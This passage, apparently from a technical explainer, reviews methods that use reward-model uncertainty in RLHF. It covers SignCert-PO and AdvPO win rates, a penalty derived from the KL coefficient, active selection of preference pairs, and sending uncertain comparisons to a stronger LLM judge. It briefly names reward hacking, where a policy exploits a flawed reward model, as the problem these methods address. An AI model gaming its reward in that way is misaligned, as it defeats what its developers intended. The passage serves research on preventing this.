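Suppose ε = 0.3 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but one answer's embedding is 1 away from the group average and the other's is 4 away. Their advantages become 0.3 and −0.6. Training still makes the first answer more likely, though more slowly. It now makes the second less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average. In each batch, SignCert-PO sets ε so that the advantage changes sign for a chosen fraction q of the answers.

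Reversing the sign is hard to justify as caution. With ε = 0.3 and a distance of 1, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.29 and an advantage of −0.01 becomes 0.29. The reward model scores these two answers almost equally, yet training now strongly favours the one with the lower score. Setting both advantages to zero would keep the unreliable signs from affecting training.

The version of SignCert-PO described so far uses no information about the training data. Ono and colleagues also describe a version that does, in which the adversary chooses from an ellipsoid defined by the logistic-weighted matrix H_σ. This version subtracts ε·u(e − ē), with the width u computed from H_σ, so for an above-average answer the result is the lower end of the interval for its lead over the group average. The two versions can subtract very different amounts. With the matrix H = diag(1, 101) from the polite-answers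 example (leaving out the logistic weights), a deviation of length 0.5 has a width of 0.50 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second, but the version without training data subtracts the same amount for both. The experiments use only the version without training data, so they do not test this use of the interval.

Ono and colleagues first illustrate the method on an artificial problem with eight possible answers and six features. The proxy scores two answers highest, but their true advantages are negative and their embeddings lie far from the others. Plain training settled on these two. A shared adversary helped somewhat, and SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward. However, the shared adversary could move the head equally far in every direction, while AdvPO's can move it further where training data are scarce, so the example does not show how AdvPO would have done.

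### A second set of results for AdvPO

They then tested language models, with their own implementation of AdvPO among the baselines. A gold model labelled the preference data and judged the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer. Figures with ± are means and standard deviations over three random seeds, and the others come from a single run.

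| Task and model | Starting model | Plain Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 ± 0.2 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 47.0 ± 2.6 | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 ± 0.4 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 69.1 | 72.0 ± 4.2 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 ± 0.4 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 ± 0.7 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 36.0 ± 7.0 | 48.6 ± 2.1 |
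| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 ± 0.6 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

AdvPO more than doubled the plain method's win rate with Pythia 1B but fell nine points below it with Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same task. With the two larger models on TL;DR, AdvPO's win rate was within the plain method's variation between seeds. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, plain training made both models worse than before training. AdvPO left them at about their starting level, and SignCert-PO clearly improved on that level only for the smaller model.

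The ranking on Pythia 1B does not seem to be due to the choice of judge. When an unrelated model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the same policies, the win rates fell to 13.3% for the plain method, 25.1% for AdvPO and 43.7% for SignCert-PO, but their order stayed the same. AdvPO was still far from solving the problem. Its summary of one Reddit post about dating is mostly fragments separated by slashes and ends by repeating "worried about outcome".

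Ono and colleagues tuned every method, not just AdvPO, by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, and the results depended heavily on the settings. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO's win rate was 20.3% at q = 0.1, no better than plain training, and 60.0% at q = 0.4. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best setting was q = 0.1, and q = 0.4 gave 60.1%, below plain training. Using one model's best setting on the other would have lost the benefit or made the policy worse.

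When training stops also matters. The 21.0% win rate for plain training with Pythia 1B was measured after all 2,000 steps. At its best point during training, it averaged 55.8%, higher than AdvPO's final 47.0% and not far below SignCert-PO's best of 62.1%. Most of the benefit in this setting therefore came from avoiding a late collapse. Stopping early would have achieved much of this benefit, but Ono and colleagues could find the best point only because they had a gold model.

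Another experiment raises doubts about how much the embeddings contributed. A variant that omits the distance from the group average, ‖e − ē‖, and reduces every advantage by the same amount had a 54.3% win rate with Pythia 1B. About 85% of SignCert-PO's improvement over the plain method therefore remained without any estimate of how uncertain each answer's score was. Including the distance added less than six points. A width computed from the training data might or might not add more.

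The gains also depended on having a poor reward model. With about five times as many preference pairs, the plain method's win rate on TL;DR rose from 21.0% to 63.3% for Pythia 1B and from 66.9% to 94.5% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. At its best setting, SignCert-PO added about five points for Pythia and one for Qwen. With 20 times as many pairs, the Pythia reward model had begun to overfit, and SignCert-PO did worse than the plain method at every q. These results for larger datasets come from single runs.

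### How large should the penalty be?

All these methods have a multiplier to tune. Hahami and colleagues propose a value that follows from the KL coefficient β. Suppose the reward model gives each answer a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ² instead of a single score. They argue that the policy should then train on

μ − σ²/(2β).

The derivation uses an adversary that can replace the distribution with a worse one, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. For a Gaussian, the adversary does best by lowering the mean without changing the variance. Lowering the mean by a incurs a penalty of βa²/(2σ²). The reduction in reward minus the penalty is largest at a = σ²/β, where the reward falls by σ²/β and the penalty is half that, so the net reduction is σ²/(2β).

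The last-layer Laplace approximation supplies a suitable Gaussian, with σ equal to the width u computed from H_σ. The penalty is then proportional to u², and equals 10u² with β = 0.05, the value Zhang and colleagues used when training on human labels. Compared with using the lower end of the interval with b = 2, this penalty is smaller for familiar answers and much larger for unfamiliar ones. At a width of 0.1, it subtracts 0.1 points from the score instead of 0.2, and at a width of 1, it subtracts 10 points instead of 2.

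If every width is too small by the same factor, a developer who tunes b can compensate by choosing a larger b. The fixed rule has no multiplier to tune, so the widths themselves must be correct. Halving the widths cuts the penalty to a quarter. In well-covered directions, leaving out the logistic weights does this when the margins are close to zero, and makes the penalty about 22 times too small when all the margins are three points. The regulariser matters even more. In a direction without data, an embedding of length 1 has u² = 1/λ, so the penalty is 100 points with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 points with λ = 0.001. Hahami and colleagues therefore call calibration essential. They suggest that the tuned multipliers in earlier work on ensembles may have been compensating for poorly calibrated variances.

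The derivation does not establish that a penalty is right. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian argument that leads to μ + σ²/(2β), which raises the scores of uncertain answers. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and average it over the possible rewards, which gives extra weight to the chance that an answer is very good. They choose the negative sign because they want to prevent reward hacking. If a developer only wants the highest expected reward and fully trusts the Gaussian distribution, the variance drops out and the developer should train the policy on μ alone. A penalty therefore makes sense for developers who want protection against bad outcomes or doubt that the distribution is correct.

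The KL coefficient also doesn't fully determine the size of the penalty. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that one β limits how far the policy moves from its starting point and the other limits how far the adversary can distort the reward. They set the two equal for simplicity and note that one could instead be a multiple of the other, cβ. The paper is purely theoretical and gives no evidence for a particular value of c, so developers who doubt that c = 1 would again have a multiplier to tune.

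## Can the interval tell people which answers to label or check?

A wide interval means an answer's high score may be a mistake, so developers have reason to avoid the answer when they train a policy. It is also a good candidate for labeling, because a label would help expose the mistake. Researchers call it active learning when an algorithm picks the examples that people label, instead of drawing them at random.

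### What one more label adds

Labelling a pair with embedding difference Δ adds ΔΔᵀ to the difference matrix H. One measure of how much this helps is the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible weights, which for a fixed radius is proportional to 1/√(det H). The new determinant is

det(H + ΔΔᵀ) = det H · (1 + ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ).

To see why, let v = H^−½Δ and write the new matrix as H^½(I + vvᵀ)H^½. The middle factor stretches vectors along v by 1 + ‖v‖² and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so its determinant is 1 + ‖v‖², and ‖v‖² equals u(Δ)². The logarithm of the determinant therefore grows by

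log(1 + u(Δ)²),

and the pair with the widest interval shrinks the ellipsoid most. Choosing data to maximise the determinant is known as D-optimal design, a method that statisticians developed for planning experiments.

For example, suppose λ = 1 and annotators have compared a hundred pairs that differ by (1,0,0) and four that differ by (0,1,0), so H = diag(101, 5, 1). The developers have four candidate pairs and can collect only two more labels.

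| Difference Δ | Width now | Width after labelling (0,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

They start with (0,0,1), which gains log 2 = 0.69. This label also narrows the interval for the similar second pair, so they choose (0,2,0) next, which gains log 1.8 = 0.59. Together the two labels multiply the determinant by 3.6. Labeling the two widest pairs from the original list would multiply it by only 2.9, because those pairs partly duplicate each other.

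The logistic weights change the ranking of pairs. If the reward model gives one answer a probability p of being preferred, the gain becomes log(1 + p(1 − p)·u(Δ)²), with the width computed from H_σ. A pair with a width of 3 and a predicted probability of 99% has a gain of 0.09, while a pair with a width of 1 and a predicted probability of 50% has a gain of 0.22. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare pairs with very lopsided predictions to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

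### Guarantees

Das and colleagues prove that random selection can fail badly. In their example, applied here to 10,000 prompts, the two answers differ by (1, 0) for 9,999 prompts and by (−0.5, 0.87) for the last. The better answer leads by 9.2 points in every pair. If annotators label 100 random pairs, there is at least a 98% chance that they never see the last pair and that their labels all agree. The fitted head then puts all its weight on the first number and ranks the answers in the last pair in the wrong order. An algorithm that always picks the pair with the widest interval would select that pair by the second label.

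Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), works this way, and they prove that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. The focus on the worst prompt matters because the loss from random selection in this example, averaged over all 10,000 prompts, is less than a thousandth of a point.

Developers may also see pairs one at a time and have to decide immediately whether to request a label. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) requests one only if the width exceeds a threshold Γ. The requests eventually stop because each one adds at least log(1 + Γ²) to the log-determinant, while n differences of length at most 1 can add no more than d·log(1 + n/(dλ)) in total. With d = 4,096, λ = 1 and Γ = 0.5, the algorithm can request at most about 46,000 labels, however many pairs arrive. Their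 theorem also bounds the total reward lost through poor choices, but it assumes that the best answer to every prompt has a higher reward than the others by at least a known amount.

### Tests against random selection

Early results were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on 4,096 comparisons of summaries, choosing each comparison from 16 random candidates. Neither of their two ensemble-based selection rules significantly outperformed random selection. Picking the pairs whose predicted preference probability was closest to 50% didn't either, perhaps because people disagree about many such pairs, which makes the labels noisy. The ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with its error, so the experiment tested active learning only with weak uncertainty estimates.

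Das and colleagues later reported much larger gains from using the width. On film reviews, a GPT-2 reward model trained on 5% of the available pairs, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. But a sentiment classifier labeled the pairs, always preferring the more positive text, so the labels contained no disagreement. With Gemma-2B on the Anthropic HH dialogues, a policy trained with APO's choices beat one trained with random choices on about 60% of prompts. For that experiment, Das and colleagues included extra pairs of nearly equal quality in the pool, which they acknowledge probably put random selection at a disadvantage.

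Shen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight selection rules, using three language models and two datasets, with gold reward models supplying the labels. D-optimal selection with logistic weights ranked answers more accurately than the other rules for the same number of labels, and its results varied less between runs. The other rules included D-optimal selection without the weights, so APO probably wastes some labels by dropping them in practice. Smaller batches also worked better. APO's practical version selects all the pairs with the widest intervals in a batch at once, which risks the duplication in the example above.

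The experiment by Ji and colleagues is weaker evidence for the width than it might appear, because it never used the width. They adapted their algorithm to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. This version requests a label when the predicted scores of two answers are close, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. With 32,000 requested labels, it averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with 62,000. Without the self-generated labels, it averaged at most 58.5, even with 43,000 requested labels, while an ordinary DPO run scored 58.6 after about 36,000. The improvement seems to come from the self-generated labels.

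Cercola and colleagues used their last-layer Laplace approximation to choose pairs, with Pythia-70M as the language model. For each prompt, they sampled one plausible head and took the answer it scored highest. A setting, α, determined the second answer. At α = 0, it was the answer whose chance of beating the first was most uncertain, and at α = 1, it was another strong answer. A separate reward model, PairRM, labeled the pairs. The table gives the trained reward model's accuracy on new comparisons.

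| Selection | 1,400 labels (mean of three runs) | 3,500 labels (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| α = 0 | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| α = 1 | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat random pairs, but choosing uncertain opponents made almost no difference with 1,400 labels and gave the worst of the three results with 3,500. Much of the benefit may come from comparing strong answers with each other, although the choice of the first answer depends on the Laplace approximation at every α. Random selection did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, which suggests that chance considerably affects these figures.

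### Wide intervals that don't need a label

A wide interval may not matter if it lies entirely on one side of zero. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model's main task is to rank answers correctly, so annotators should label pairs whose order is still in doubt. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

b·u(Δ) − |ŵ·Δ|,

which is how far the interval extends past zero. If one pair has the interval 5 ± 3 and another has 0.2 ± 1, APO would choose the first and this rule the second.

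In theory, the new rule can take far fewer labels. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small margin ε and the rest with a margin of 1. Always picking the pair with the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every ranking, because it keeps returning to pairs whose ranking is already clear. The new rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

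In practice the advantage was smaller. On Anthropic HH, with a frozen Gemma encoder and 50 runs, the new rule gave consistently higher accuracy than APO, D-optimal design, random selection and two other rules. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, as expected of a rule that keeps narrowing intervals that already exclude zero. When Zhao and Jun used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, the new rule's improvement over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals for the improvements over other rules included zero.

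The better rule also depends on how the reward model will be used. For ranking the two answers in each pair of a fixed pool, only the sign of each margin matters. Policy training produces new answers, and a label can narrow the intervals for these new answers even if it doesn't change the order of its own pair.

### Odd pairs and unanswerable questions

Choosing the pairs with the widest intervals may also favour comparisons between a sensible answer and a garbled one, because width grows with the length of Δ. The logistic weight reduces this problem, but only once the head predicts the result confidently.

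Questions that annotators cannot answer are a worse problem. If annotators guess, about half will choose each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this split is good evidence that the two scores are equal. The labels contain no information about the scores, yet H grows as usual and the interval narrows. The algorithm will eventually select other questions, but the unjustifiably narrow interval remains. Partial noise has a similar but milder effect. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a label on two equally good answers carries only 16% of the information that H_σ counts for it.

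The experiments above cannot show how common this is, because they took their labels from existing datasets or other models instead of asking people new questions. Shen and colleagues found that all eight rules became more efficient when the algorithm could also compare answers to different prompts. This makes sense, because such comparisons cover directions that cancel out when both answers share a prompt. But a person may have no idea whether a recipe or a cover letter is the better answer to its prompt, even though a gold model can easily score both.

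### Retraining between rounds

If developers retrain the encoder after each round of labelling, a direction that earlier labels covered well may split into several directions, some of which those labels cover poorly.

Moderate retraining does not seem to remove the benefit. Shen and colleagues retrained a small network with three hidden layers after every round and used its last layer as the embedding. The language model stayed fixed, so retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. Cercola and colleagues also retrained more than the head, updating the last two layers (about 6 million parameters) after every 200 labels. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned the entire network and found no gain from active learning, but they used ensembles, so we can't attribute that result to the changing features.

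### Sending doubtful comparisons to a stronger judge

Developers can use the same idea while a policy is training, when there is no time to ask people. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, the reward model with an SNGP layer passes the comparisons it is uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict. For a pair of answers with random features φ, the reward model's uncertainty is

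√(1 + c·φᵀΣφ),

where c is a scaling constant and Σ is the inverse of a matrix with the same form as H_σ, with φ in place of Δ. The value is close to 1 for familiar pairs, and the researchers tried thresholds between 1.20 and 1.45. They deliberately ignored how close the predicted probability was to 50%, since a stronger judge cannot resolve a question on which people simply differ.

The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge, on two benchmarks.

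| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from sending all of them. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so the share of calls avoided overstates the time saved. But sending the most uncertain 9.2% took 245 seconds and gave about the same accuracy as sending a random 42.5%, which took 541 seconds.

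The effect on trained policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with no judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of comparisons, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number chosen at random.

Unlike active learning, this procedure does not improve the reward model. The judge's verdict affects only one training step, and the matrix stays the same, so the next similar pair goes to the judge again. The researchers suggest adding the verdicts to the reward model's training data, or sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, which would also give the reward model labels on the kinds of answers the policy now writes.
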